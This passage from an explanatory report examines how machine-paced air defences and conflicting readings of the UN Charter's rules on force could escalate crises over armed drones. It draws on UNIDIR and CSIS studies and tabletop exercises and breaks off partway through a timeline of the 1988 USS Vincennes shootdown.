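# How fast automated responses and conflicting readings of international law could escalate crises over armed drones

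## Armed drones, escalation and the law on using force

An armed drone is an aircraft with no crew on board that carries weapons or is itself the weapon. Military and diplomatic papers also call it an uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) or, together with its ground control equipment, an uncrewed aerial system (UAS). At first, the few states that had armed drones used them mostly for surveillance and targeted strikes where nobody could shoot back. Many more states own them now, and some fly them close to or across the borders of countries with air forces and air defences, which can set off a crisis between governments.

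The two main worries about a crisis over armed drones are that automated or machine-paced reactions could happen too fast for the people who should be deciding, and that each government could act on its own reading of the rules on force and airspace and see the other's actions as aggression. In both cases, the crisis could escalate further than either side wants. There is also a serious argument that drones make crises easier to contain, because a government that loses one has no pilot's death to avenge.

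### Which drones, and what matters about them

There is no universal classification of drones, but *Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), broadly divides them by wing type. Drones with rotors take off from a small space and manoeuvre well, but they use a lot of energy. Fixed-wing drones carry heavier loads, fly much farther and can stay over one place for longer.

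In a crisis, it matters whether the operator wants the drone back. A remote pilot flies a reusable armed drone to watch an area and perhaps fire a missile, then brings it back. A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target, and one that can circle while waiting for a target is called a loitering munition. Russia's Geran-2, based on the Iranian Shahed-136, is probably the best-known one-way attack drone. Soldiers and armed groups also use cheap commercial drones, fitting them with explosives or crashing them into targets.

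*Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter on 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes one-way attack drones as growing more like short-range missiles as their guidance and propulsion improve. Armed forces used drones that year to hit infrastructure deep inside enemy territory and to overwhelm air defences with mass salvos. Some attackers launched them from inside the country under attack. Air-defence officers can therefore no longer assume that a slow object on radar poses little threat. No binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones.

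Several features of drones can affect a crisis, and *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a 2018 UNIDIR study by Woodhams and Borrie, covers most of them. The most obvious is that drones have no crew on board who could be killed. This makes a government more willing to send a drone somewhere risky, and it may also make the other side more willing to shoot at it. Whether the two effects cancel out is an empirical question, and much of the argument about drones depends on the answer.

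Drones can also watch an opponent's tanks for hours, which should make the government operating them less likely to panic about what the tanks are doing. But the people being watched may take the surveillance as preparation for a strike. They have some reason to, because an armed drone carries both the sensor and the weapon. Its operator does not have to call in a bomber, so the time from sighting to strike can be very short, depending on who has to approve the shot.

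A drone's remote pilot depends on radio and satellite links, which an enemy can disrupt. Jamming can block the radio link to the drone or its satellite navigation signals. Spoofing replaces the navigation signals with false ones, so the drone misjudges its position. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot can take manual control when the electronics fail. A drone has no pilot aboard to do this, so it may cross a border by accident. UNIDIR notes that such interference also gives designers a reason to build drones that navigate on their own. One side's jamming therefore encourages the other to rely less on human control.

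Finally, it is hard for anyone but the user to tell whether a drone is armed, and from the ground a reconnaissance flight can look the same as the start of an attack. Woodhams and Borrie warn that a government in doubt may assume the worst.

### Crisis, escalation and thresholds

A crisis is a period in which a state believes it must respond to a threat within a limited time, and in which fighting looks likely but not inevitable. The time limit distinguishes a crisis from an ordinary dispute, which can last for decades without any use of force.

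Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Sending one drone over a capital that no drone has ever reached may well be an escalation, while adding ten to a battlefield that already has a thousand hardly is. Escalation can be vertical, meaning more intense violence, or horizontal, which *Back to the Brink*, a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, treats as a sidestep into a new place, time or domain.

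Analysts distinguish three forms by what the actor intended:

- **Accidental escalation** comes from an act nobody planned, such as a malfunction or a misidentified target. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.
- **Inadvertent escalation** comes from a deliberate act that the other side, unexpectedly, takes to have crossed a threshold. In 1995 NATO planners fired cruise missiles at an air-defence target in Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders read the arrival of a new weapon as a major step up in the war.
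- **Deliberate escalation** comes from a decision to cross a threshold that the actor knows is there. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A threat of punishment can deter a government from escalating on purpose, but it can't prevent inadvertent escalation, because the government doesn't know that it faces a choice. Better information helps in that case, though warnings can be missed. In 1950 China tried to signal that it would enter the Korean War if UN forces kept advancing north, but the signals were too subtle for Washington to take seriously. Preventing accidents mostly requires better engineering and a habit of checking before firing. Concerns about the speed of automated responses are largely about accidental escalation and partly about inadvertent escalation, while concerns about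 conflicting readings of the law are almost entirely about inadvertent escalation.

Real incidents can involve both accident and intent. A state may deliberately retaliate for an accident it mistook for an attack, and nobody outside a government can be sure what that government intended.

### Why limits hold, and why drones strain them

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, asked how enemies keep a conflict limited when they have little reason to trust each other. According to Woodhams and Borrie's account of his 1960s books, a limit holds when each side expects the other to respect it and believes the other expects the same of it. This can happen without a signed agreement if both sides can independently identify the same line, such as a border, a class of weapon or a type of target nobody has yet attacked. Tradition and precedent make some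 lines stand out more than others. "No nuclear weapons" is one such line, and every year without nuclear use strengthens it.

Armed drones have little history, so they offer few such lines. A government may think sending a drone is a milder step than sending a pilot, while the government whose airspace it enters sees a foreign military aircraft like any other. The reverse can happen a few minutes later, when the defender thinks shooting down a machine is a mild response and the owner sees the destruction of expensive military property. Woodhams and Borrie raised both possibilities in 2018 and linked them to the secrecy in which states had been working out their own rules for drones.

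Drones have been used heavily since 2018, but much of that use has been in open wars, where the sides have already crossed the largest threshold. On Schelling's logic, this practice should by now have produced some shared expectations. It shows fairly well what a drone strike means between armies that are already fighting, but much less well what one drone means when it strays into a country at peace. Expectations about such cases have to come from the cases themselves, so the first few governments to face them are improvising.

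### The speed route

The worry about speed is a claim about a chain of events:

1. A sensor detects an object.
2. Software, an operator or both classify it: whose it is, whether it is armed, where it is going.
3. A weapon fires, on its own or on a recommendation that a person has seconds to accept.
4. The other side's forces answer, possibly through automated systems of their own.
5. Political leaders on both sides learn what has happened when the losses already limit what they can choose.

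Classification looks like the weakest point. *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia’s Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025), an analysis on the American law and security site Just Security, includes remarks by NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, on what a commander has to weigh before engaging an intruder. His list included the intruder's intent, its armament and the potential risk to forces, civilians and infrastructure. A radar track gives position, height and speed but not intent, which usually has to come from a person who knows what else is going on that day.

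How much that person can contribute depends on the procedure. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack, while with a human *on the loop*, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. A drone that only steers itself after losing its satellite signal is not an autonomous weapon, because a person may still choose the target.

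A human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Operators do this because the machine is usually right, checking takes time, and overruling a correct warning may get colleagues killed. So even if a procedure requires human approval for every shot, some shots may be fired without anyone really judging them. A useful review of an incident would cover what the operator could have known and how many seconds they had to find out, as well as whether someone approved the shot.

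The feared escalation happens only if every step in the sequence occurs. The sequence stops if an operator holds fire, if the other side waits for orders before responding, or if a phone call gets through in time. If an automated system shoots down a drone over its own country's territory and the two governments then talk, the response has been fast but has caused little escalation. HCSS argues that once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself, even if the original stakes were small. This is one reason the later steps might happen more often than one would hope.

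History gives some reason for doubt. The essay *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have ever broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a strong argument against the most alarming version of the speed route, in which machines start a war without any decision by political leaders. It is weaker against a milder version, in which leaders remain in charge but an automated exchange leaves them with worse options than they had an hour before. Leaders in most past crises also had hours or days to step back, and it is disputed whether they would do as well with minutes.

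### The legal route

The legal chain starts when two governments classify the same act differently. Suppose one sends a drone on a flight that it considers lawful, or at worst a minor trespass. The other classifies the flight as an armed attack and uses force in what it regards as self-defence. The first government, which does not believe its flight was an armed attack, sees this response as an unprovoked attack on its own forces and also claims self-defence. Both governments can then sincerely believe they are the defender.

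Governments probably often decide what to do first and find a legal justification afterwards, so conflicting legal statements after an incident are not enough to show that a disagreement about the law drove the escalation. The governments may instead have disagreed about facts, such as which side of a line the drone was on, which a shared reading of the law would not have settled. Better evidence is the letter that Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state to send to the Security Council when it uses force in self-defence, because it commits the government to a position. Rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when its forces may fire, are also better evidence. Lawyers help write them before any crisis, so a legal reading can shape a decision taken in two minutes with no lawyer in the room, but the rules are usually secret.

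### The basic rules

International law has separate rules for when a state may use force (*jus ad bellum*) and how it must fight (*jus in bello*), and a state can comply with one set while violating the other. Some terms appear in both, which causes confusion. Proportionality in self-defence limits force to what is needed to end the attack. Proportionality in the conduct of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A drone strike that kills no civilians passes the second test but may still fail the first. The legal questions that could contribute to escalation mainly concern when a state may use force.

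Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and another state's military aircraft may not enter without permission. The same holds above the territorial sea, which extends up to twelve nautical miles from the coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage there, but aircraft do not. According to Just Security, a drone that enters by mistake still violates sovereignty unless the cause was beyond the control of the state operating it and did not result from that state's neglect. Governments could disagree over whether a drone sent off course by spoofing meets that condition.

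Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states. Firing a missile at another country's base is plainly a use of force, but it is less clear whether sending in an armed drone that circles and leaves is one too. In the 1986 *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken the ban on force by attacking Nicaraguan ports and by arming and training the contra rebels, but treated unauthorised American overflights as a breach of sovereignty. Just Security favours a case-by-case approach in which an intrusion can amount to a use of force without any physical damage, depending on factors such as the aircraft's weapons, its route, its response to warnings and the political climate. Governments can therefore argue either way about whether a drone flight was a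 use of force.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The response must be necessary, meaning that no feasible peaceful means would do, and proportionate. Many governments also claim the right to act against an *imminent* attack, one that is about to happen, although Article 51 mentions only an attack that occurs. Imminence is hard to judge with drones. A defender who waits for proof may wait too long if the drone can strike moments after finding a target, but the same drone may have come only to take pictures. Whether a state may shoot down an intruding drone over its own territory is a partly separate question, since the state may have grounds other than self-defence.

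### How grave must an armed attack be?

The Charter uses the terms "use of force" in Article 2(4) and "armed attack" in Article 51, and lawyers have argued for decades about how far they differ. The United States says they do not. Koh (2012), speaking as the State Department's chief lawyer in *International Law in Cyberspace*, said the United States had long held that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. The speech was about computer attacks, but the position also covers bombs and drones. Koh added that the response must still be necessary and proportionate, and acknowledged that other countries disagree with the American view.

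The International Court of Justice is the main authority for the opposing view. By twelve votes to three, it rejected the American claim to have been defending Nicaragua's neighbours. It held that only the gravest forms of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as an "armed attack". A victim can claim self-defence only against such an attack, and its allies have no right to join in an armed response to anything less. According to Just Security, most states agree with the Court.

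On the Court's view, a state can suffer a series of small illegal attacks, each too slight to permit self-defence, and cheap drones are well suited to delivering them. On the American view, even the first small attack may justify a forcible response, so there is one less legal barrier to escalation. In Schelling's terms, the Court's threshold could serve as a dividing line, but only if both sides expect it to. The threshold is also imprecise. The article in Just Security accepts the Court's standard but still concludes that a state could reasonably treat some intrusions by attack-capable drones as armed attacks.

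Two invented neighbours on bad terms, Arva and Belmar, illustrate the difference. One night a Belmari drone drops a small bomb on an unstaffed Arvan radar post near the border and flies home. The bomb wrecks the antenna but hurts nobody. Belmar says the drone lost its navigation and released the bomb because of a fault. Arva doesn't believe this, and its intelligence service reports that two more drones are being fuelled at the airstrip the first one flew from.

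Under the American reading, the bomb was an armed attack, and Arva may hit the airstrip if it has no peaceful way to stop the next flight and uses no more force than it needs to stop it. Under the Court's reading, one broken antenna is probably too little damage to count as an armed attack. In that case Arva may protest, demand compensation, go to the Security Council and prepare to stop the next drone over its own soil, but neither Arva nor an ally may strike inside Belmar in response to the bomb on the radar post. Arva's lawyers could still argue that the fuelled drones are themselves an imminent armed attack, but they would need to show that it would do much more harm than the first bomb did.

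Suppose Arva follows the American reading and Belmar follows the Court's. Arva destroys the airstrip, killing four technicians, and believes it has stopped an attack in progress. Belmar believes it suffered a technical fault, offered an explanation, and was then bombed. Four deaths and a ruined airstrip are far graver than a broken antenna, so Belmar may well conclude that they meet even the Court's stricter test. It then claims self-defence for its response.

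A shared reading of the law would have helped. If both states had followed the Court, Arva would have had no legal case for the airstrip strike unless it could show that a much graver attack was imminent. Under the American view, Belmar could in principle have accepted the strike as lawful, but only if it also accepted Arva's intelligence about the two drones, which Arva probably would not have shared. If there had been no second flight to stop, the strike would have been unlawful on either reading, because force used only to punish is not self-defence.

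## UNIDIR's 2018 study and crisis exercise on armed drones

UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations. It is based in Geneva, where much of the world's disarmament diplomacy takes place, and governments and foundations fund it through voluntary contributions. It can't bind states, but it can study a problem before governments negotiate over it and get diplomats to think it through. In 2018, Woodhams and Borrie wrote a paper for the institute on drones and escalation, and on 20 November the institute ran a one-day crisis exercise on armed drones for a small group of diplomats and military advisers.

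The drones of 2018 were easy to shoot down, so they were of limited use against a well-equipped enemy. Woodhams and Borrie mainly argue that even these drones could make escalation harder to manage, mostly because nobody had agreed what it meant to send one.

### Secret rules and unclear signals

The argument starts from the secrecy in which states were developing their own rules for drones. They had mostly used armed drones on clandestine missions, often with the quiet consent of the government whose territory the drones crossed. Outsiders rarely knew the rules of engagement and sometimes couldn't tell whether a strike was part of an armed conflict, which affects what law applies to it.

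Governments in a crisis communicate partly by moving military forces, which works only if both sides interpret a move in roughly the same way. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officials in Washington worried about what a blockade would signal to Soviet leaders. Navies have since had decades to learn what a surveillance ship off another country's coast usually means. States had no such experience with armed drones, and secrecy made it harder to gain. A government may also fly a drone without intending to signal anything.

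Several governments that had dealt with foreign drones made statements suggesting they thought the senders were exploiting the ambiguity to test their resolve. Woodhams and Borrie add that an operator could deliberately send a drone across a border and then blame a malfunction. If that became common, governments would presumably stop believing true claims of malfunction too.

### Crashes, mistaken targets and disputed ground

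Genuine malfunctions were frequent. More than 400 large American military drones crashed between 2001 and 2016, and 194 of those crashes cost the US military over $1 million each. Woodhams and Borrie take these figures from records released after a freedom of information request, and add that armed drones have crashed at a far higher rate than crewed aircraft. They use American figures because the United States had flown the most and disclosed the most, and they doubt that newer users will do better.

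The totals show that drones fail often, but not how many of these drones came down in or near a hostile country. A crash across a disputed border is a diplomatic incident, not just a financial loss for the air force as it would be on a runway in Nevada.

People also pick the wrong targets. One study of official American figures found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties from US drone operations in Afghanistan. Most often, someone mistook an innocent person's behaviour for a fighter's, or assumed that people near a known fighter belonged to his group. Drones have also killed allies. An American strike killed fifteen Afghan police officers in Helmand province in July 2017, and an Iraqi drone killed nine members of an allied militia in January 2016. Both crews were supporting friendly troops in close combat. An adversary would have far less reason than an ally to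 forgive such mistakes.

In wars with many parties, it may not be clear who is behind a drone attack. Several states and armed groups flew drones in Syria, often with foreign backers, so a victim could easily blame the wrong one. After a drone attack on Khmeimim, Russia's air base there, Russian military officials suggested that the United States had helped the attackers. But Russia used the attack to justify retaliation against armed groups in Idlib province, and the accusation did not lead to a fight with the United States.

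Woodhams and Borrie consider disputed territory especially dangerous. Tension there is already high, and a drone is less responsive than a crewed aircraft to radio calls, which removes one chance to clear up a misunderstanding. Repeated flights can add to the danger because the sender may regard each one as trivial while the other government keeps count and eventually concludes that the sender is trying to shift the border.

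Their last worry was about drones that did not yet exist. If a drone could survive modern air defences, its owner might use it to open a war by destroying radars and missile sites, and a nervous rival might attack first to prevent that. Because development programmes are secret, rivals' fears matter more here than the drone's actual abilities. So far, attackers have overwhelmed air defences with large numbers of cheap drones, as SIPRI describes, rather than with a single sophisticated one. The fear of a surprise attack applies to cheap drones as well.

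### Can surveillance calm a crisis?

Woodhams and Borrie also report the opposing argument, made by the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann in an academic exchange. A government that can watch its opponent's forces continuously has better information and should make better decisions. The opponent, knowing this, has less to gain from a surprise attack because the defender would see the preparations and counter them, an effect strategists call deterrence by denial.

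Michael Boyle, another political scientist, replied that governments may not be able to process so much material, and that vivid video could reinforce their biases and encourage hasty responses. Horowitz and his colleagues answered that states would probably design their decision-making around how much they could process. Woodhams and Borrie don't think outsiders can settle the question, because states keep their decision-making procedures secret.

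Their other objection, that the people under surveillance may take it for the start of an attack, seems stronger. In 2018 a growing number of the states that flew unarmed drones were buying armed ones, which made that reading more plausible. But arming a drone doesn't make the information it gathers less useful to its owner. The owner may become calmer while the neighbour becomes more nervous, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

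### Two incidents, in the Himalayas and over Israel

In December 2017 an unarmed Indian drone crossed the Line of Actual Control, the disputed border between India and China, near the Indian state of Sikkim. The Chinese army protested that India had "invaded Chinese airspace". India replied that its operators had lost control of the drone after a technical failure. The incident involved almost everything that Woodhams and Borrie warn about: contested ground, a malfunction, and a public accusation of invasion. The two governments still resolved the matter through diplomatic channels. It probably helped that the drone was unarmed and had crashed, so no commander had to decide within minutes how to respond.

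The second incident, on 10 February 2018, escalated much further. Schaus and Johnson (2018) describe it more fully in *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Israeli forces shot down an Iranian drone that had taken off from a Syrian air base and entered Israeli airspace. Eight Israeli jets then bombed Iranian targets in Syria, including the base. As the jets returned, Syrian forces fired missiles at them and brought down an F-16, believed to be the first Israeli aircraft lost to enemy fire in decades. Both pilots ejected and survived. Israel responded with a second wave of strikes on twelve Iranian and Syrian targets, and said it had hit eight. Russia, which had troops in Syria, then protested that the strikes had endangered them. Two months later, Israel said publicly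 that the drone had been carrying explosives.

Everyone in this sequence seems to have acted deliberately. There are no reports of an automated system acting faster than its operators could control, and Israel chose to do more than defend its airspace when it launched the first raid. Schaus and Johnson think Israel attacked the base because losing one drone would not have hurt Iran enough to deter it from sending another. This counts against the view that drones keep crises small. If losing a drone hardly hurts its owner, a defender who wants to deter further flights has a reason to attack something more valuable, and to send pilots to do it.

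Woodhams and Borrie acknowledge that this was unusual. Few states had responded to a drone incursion with anything more drastic than destroying or disrupting the drone, although most of the drones had been unarmed.

### What American officials told CSIS

Woodhams and Borrie lean on the CSIS study for their claim that people judge a drone differently depending on whether it is theirs. Schaus and Johnson discussed four invented situations with current and former American policymakers and operators:

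- flying over Afghanistan with its government's consent;
- helping French troops under attack in a country such as Mali, without permission but with no risk from the local air force;
- patrolling over the East China Sea, in airspace that China claims and the United States considers international;
- attacking militants inside Pakistan after its government had threatened to fire on any drone that did so.

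Most participants began with the official position that a drone is a military aircraft like any other. They would use it in the same way and retaliate in the same way if somebody fired on it. But as the discussion went on, they came to describe drones as less risky and less provocative to send, so a commander might send one where he would not have sent a pilot. Schaus and Johnson call this a possible "new rung" on the escalation ladder.

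American flying hours are consistent with this. Intelligence and reconnaissance aircraft flew about nine times as many hours in fiscal year 2016 as in 2002, while the hours flown by crewed aircraft stayed roughly constant, so drones had added missions instead of replacing pilots. Two long wars would have raised demand for reconnaissance anyway, so not all of the growth reflects a greater willingness to take risks.

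The participants were much less relaxed about someone else's drones. A missile does the same damage whether it comes from a drone or a crewed jet, and Woodhams and Borrie report that respondents were unsure they would treat an intrusion by a drone as less serious or respond to it differently. The CSIS study goes further than their summary on one point, reporting that participants largely agreed a naval commander in international waters would be more likely to fire on a threatening drone than on a threatening crewed aircraft. One reason is that milder measures may not work against a drone. A show of force can frighten a pilot into leaving, but a remote operator may not feel threatened by it or even see it.

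Drone flights are therefore likely to become more common, and more of them are likely to end with someone opening fire. Whether this leads to more escalation depends on how each side responds. If owners take the loss of a drone calmly, many of these incidents will end there. In 2011, when Iran claimed to have forced down a secret American reconnaissance drone inside Iran, the United States hardly reacted. Schaus and Johnson suggest that the secrecy of the aircraft or its mission may have been the reason, or that the loss wasn't significant enough. If secrecy was the reason, it helped to contain the incident, which is the opposite of the effect Woodhams and Borrie fear. The greater danger may come from a defender who does more than destroy the drone, as in the Israeli case.

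This evidence is only suggestive. Schaus and Johnson don't report how many people took part, all the decisions they discussed were American, and officials may act differently with a ship at risk than they expect to in a seminar. The study also covered only large, long-range drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk. An owner who is calm about losing one of those would presumably be calmer still about losing a cheap one-way attack drone. But the defender has more reason to worry about a one-way attack drone, because its only purpose is to hit something. Later researchers have asked much larger samples of people about drone losses.

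### The exercise of 20 November 2018

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which players make decisions in an invented crisis and then learn what the other side has done. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written a book on autonomous weapons, prepared this one with UNIDIR's researchers. In *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs*, Herby (2018) describes how four teams each played one state. The teams faced each other in two pairs, and both pairs played both scenarios. A control group received each move and worked out the consequences. Every team could choose whether to use armed drones.

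In the first scenario, two regional powers claimed the same island in resource-rich waters. The organisers told the teams to defend their claims fully but to avoid anything that would lead to direct armed conflict. Only one team deployed an armed drone, and it did not use the drone to attack. The team wanted better surveillance than ships or aircraft could provide, and thought that losing a drone would create less pressure at home to escalate than losing a crew.

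The teams that kept their drones at home did so partly because they thought a drone was a weak way to assert sovereignty, since a government shows more commitment by sending people. They also had satellites, jamming and crewed aircraft available. The other side's provocation had been a weather station, and they hesitated to answer it with military equipment. Some feared that the opponent might shoot the drone down and that this would lead to escalation, although other players saw the possibility of losing a drone as a reason to send one.

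The second scenario was a civil war in a buffer state. A northern neighbour supported the government and the ethnic majority, while a minority had ties to a southern neighbour. Three of the four teams playing neighbouring states deployed and used armed drones, as did the buffer state's government. The players expected less pressure to retaliate if they lost a drone, which left them freer to choose a response. They also liked that drones were more "anonymous" than crewed aircraft and implicated their state less directly. Some said that drones would make it easier to fight a proxy war.

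The remaining team, which supported the minority, openly sent military advisers instead. It wanted the other side to understand that killing those advisers might bring the team's whole state into the war. It was also in a weak position and hoped that the UN Security Council would call for a ceasefire.

Restraint therefore prevailed in the island dispute between states, which more closely resembles the crises that most worry governments. But the organisers had told the players to avoid a war, which makes the result less reassuring. Herby reports that instruction only for the island dispute, so it may also explain part of the difference between the two scenarios. The civil war result is more worrying, because several teams chose drones for being harder to trace, and a strike that is hard to trace can be blamed on the wrong state.

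Herby concludes that the teams interpreted the same use of a drone differently, and that this could lead to miscalculation in a real conflict. The one-day exercise is enough to show that such differences are possible among intelligent people with the same briefing, but not how common they are. The participants worked in arms control diplomacy, their knowledge of drones varied, and only two were better-informed military advisers. Other people would make most of the decisions in a real crisis. The exercise also wasn't an independent test of the paper, since Scharre had commented on Woodhams and Borrie's draft.

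Some of the players thought that the key decision-makers in their countries probably cared little whether a mission used a drone or a crewed aircraft, and were probably unaware that the choice had different implications. If the players are right, governments aren't using drones to send carefully graded signals, and an opponent who reads a message into the choice of aircraft will be mistaken.

Herby also observed that a government can decide how much a drone incident matters, treating an incursion as a grave provocation if it wants to escalate or as minor if it wants to avoid escalation. This is a useful correction to the emphasis on misunderstanding, because a leader looking for a way out can more easily say a drone flight meant very little if nobody has settled what such a flight means.

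UNIDIR surveyed the participants on six issues before and after the exercise. The one marked change was that more participants afterwards thought international discussion of armed drones was not focused enough on the right topics. Herby doesn't give figures or the number of participants. He infers that states hadn't thought systematically about how the spread of armed drones would affect international stability. He may well be right, but people who have just spent a day on a set of risks are likely to say that those risks deserve more attention.

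### UNIDIR's work on autonomy

None of this 2018 work deals much with machine speed. Woodhams and Borrie wrote about signalling and secrecy, and mention autonomous weapons only in passing in their conclusion. The time pressure that concerned them was the short interval between a drone sighting a target and a person deciding to fire. They could have gone further, because they cite a 2017 study by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the navy. That study, *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, had already listed reliance on remote communications, automation or autonomy among the distinguishing features of uncrewed systems.

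UNIDIR studied autonomy separately. Between September 2020 and June 2021, it ran six regional exercises on autonomous weapons with 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries. It had already divided an attack into steps: finding the target, tracking it, making the final checks, firing, and assessing the result. It asked the experts to judge how much control people should keep at each step, from full direct control to none (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021, *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

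Few of the experts chose either extreme. They were most willing to let machines find and track targets. They generally wanted the strictest human control over firing, but if the target's location was known and civilians were at little or no risk, they split almost evenly among all the options. Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that a weapon that did everything without human control or supervision was not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. The technical part of that conclusion is out of date, because it reflected a common view among the experts that AI would stay brittle in unfamiliar conditions for the foreseeable future, and AI has improved greatly since then.

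The legal experts in these exercises accepted that a person might control a weapon just by being able to veto its actions, but they assumed that the communication link would hold, and jamming can break it. Persi Paoli and colleagues also explain what a typical military drone does when it loses its link. It starts a countdown, flies to a preset area when the time runs out, circles there, and then returns to base or comes down in a place its operators chose before the mission. This is harmless if the drone's navigation is accurate, but if someone is also spoofing its satellite signal, the drone might do all this over the wrong country.

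All four scenarios were set on land during a war already under way between two states, so the exercises did not examine how a crisis becomes a war.

UNIDIR's research specifically on drones has since focused mostly on topics other than escalation. Its list of publications in this field, *Missiles and drones*, includes technical guides from 2022 and 2023 and studies of armed groups' drones in Africa (2024) and Myanmar (2026). UNIDIR's work on escalation has moved to its programme on military AI, where drones are one of many applications.

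Concern about speed is now common in discussions of military AI. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises consultations that UNIDIR facilitated for five regions during 2025, and lists escalation, including between nuclear-armed states, among the concerns that participants consistently raised. At a three-day UN meeting in June 2026, many government and civil society participants warned that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed human judgement and make unintended escalation more likely (Arms Control Today, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). UNIDIR has also commissioned a comparison of six military powers' attitudes to AI, and Perry World House's *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) gives the preliminary results.

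Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* that some states consider the existing law on the conduct of war sufficient for AI, while others want new rules. Like most of the legal disagreements in this newer work, this one is not about who may use force first. Two governments could agree on it and still disagree about whether a drone flight was an armed attack.

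Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a scenario sometimes called a "flash war", in which two opponents' AI systems react to each other in microseconds and intensify a crisis before commanders can negotiate or stop it. They call this "perverse yet plausible". They add that slower systems that only advise a commander might also recommend overly aggressive action. They cite an earlier UNIDIR study for the flash-war scenario, but neither their passage nor the one they cite gives an example of a flash war that has happened.

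UNIDIR's earlier study, *AI and International Security* (2023), makes the argument more carefully. Like *Wars Are Not Accidents*, it accepts that accidental wars have been rare, and it observes that people under extreme tension have usually looked for a way out. The concern is that a machine would not look for one, because it has no fear of loss and would respond as programmed when a frightened official might have hesitated.

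The study illustrates this with an invented incident. An AI-based air-defence system protects a military base and must respond within eight seconds of detecting a threat. It mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack and launches its interceptors. Other states' early-warning systems detect the launch, and those states may order counter-attacks. The mistaken launch is easy to believe, but the scenario doesn't explain why another government would take an interceptor for an attack on itself and retaliate before anyone had checked.

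## Air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft in 1988 and 2003

Air defences have made real mistakes like the missile alarm in UNIDIR's fictional eight-second scenario. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side during the invasion of Iraq. None of the three aircraft was a drone, but the crews were working with automated defences and had very little time, as a crew facing a drone attack would. The cruiser's crew made their mistake despite having correct computer data, whereas the Patriot crews went along with a computer error.

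### How an automated air defence works

In an air-defence system, radar detects an object and a computer joins repeated detections into a track with a position, height, speed and heading. The software or the crew then classifies the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. If they classify it as hostile, they assign a weapon to it and fire.

Air defences classify an object by how it is flying and by its response to *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio query that a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The right military code is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders fail and airliners don't carry the military codes.

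How a person can intervene depends on the system's mode. In manual mode, the crew classifies each track, picks a weapon and fires it. In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends a classification and a weapon, but a human in the loop makes the decision. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop and the system fires unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is distracted for a few seconds has in effect approved the shot. A crew can also combine modes, for example by leaving detection and tracking to the computer while the captain keeps the firing key.

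### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

In July 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf. On the morning of 3 July, USS *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to a ship's computers, displays and missiles.

The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, USS *Stark*, by mistake the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. American orders for the Gulf included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

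Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late and climbed normally along an air route that led towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his team could compare the crew's testimony with the Aegis recordings almost second by second. This timeline comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with times in UTC and distances converted to kilometres.

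| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 87 km away at 900 feet, answering with a civil code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for any aircraft from Iran. Several people think they hear a report of an F-14. |
| 06:49 | 74 km, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning. |
| 06:50 | 63 km, 6,160 feet, still only the civil code | The identification supervisor sees a military code on a separate display and announces a possible F-14. A colleague adds that label to the large screen. One of the ship's guns jams. |
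| 06:51 | 54 km, 7,000 feet | The captain's air-warfare officer reports an F-14 to headquarters and says the ship will fire at 37 km. Another officer jumps up and says it may be an airliner. The captain raises a hand to show he has heard. |
| 06:52 | 37 km, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire. The warnings go unanswered. |
| 06:53 | 30 km, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, a petty officer begins calling out that the aircraft is descending. |
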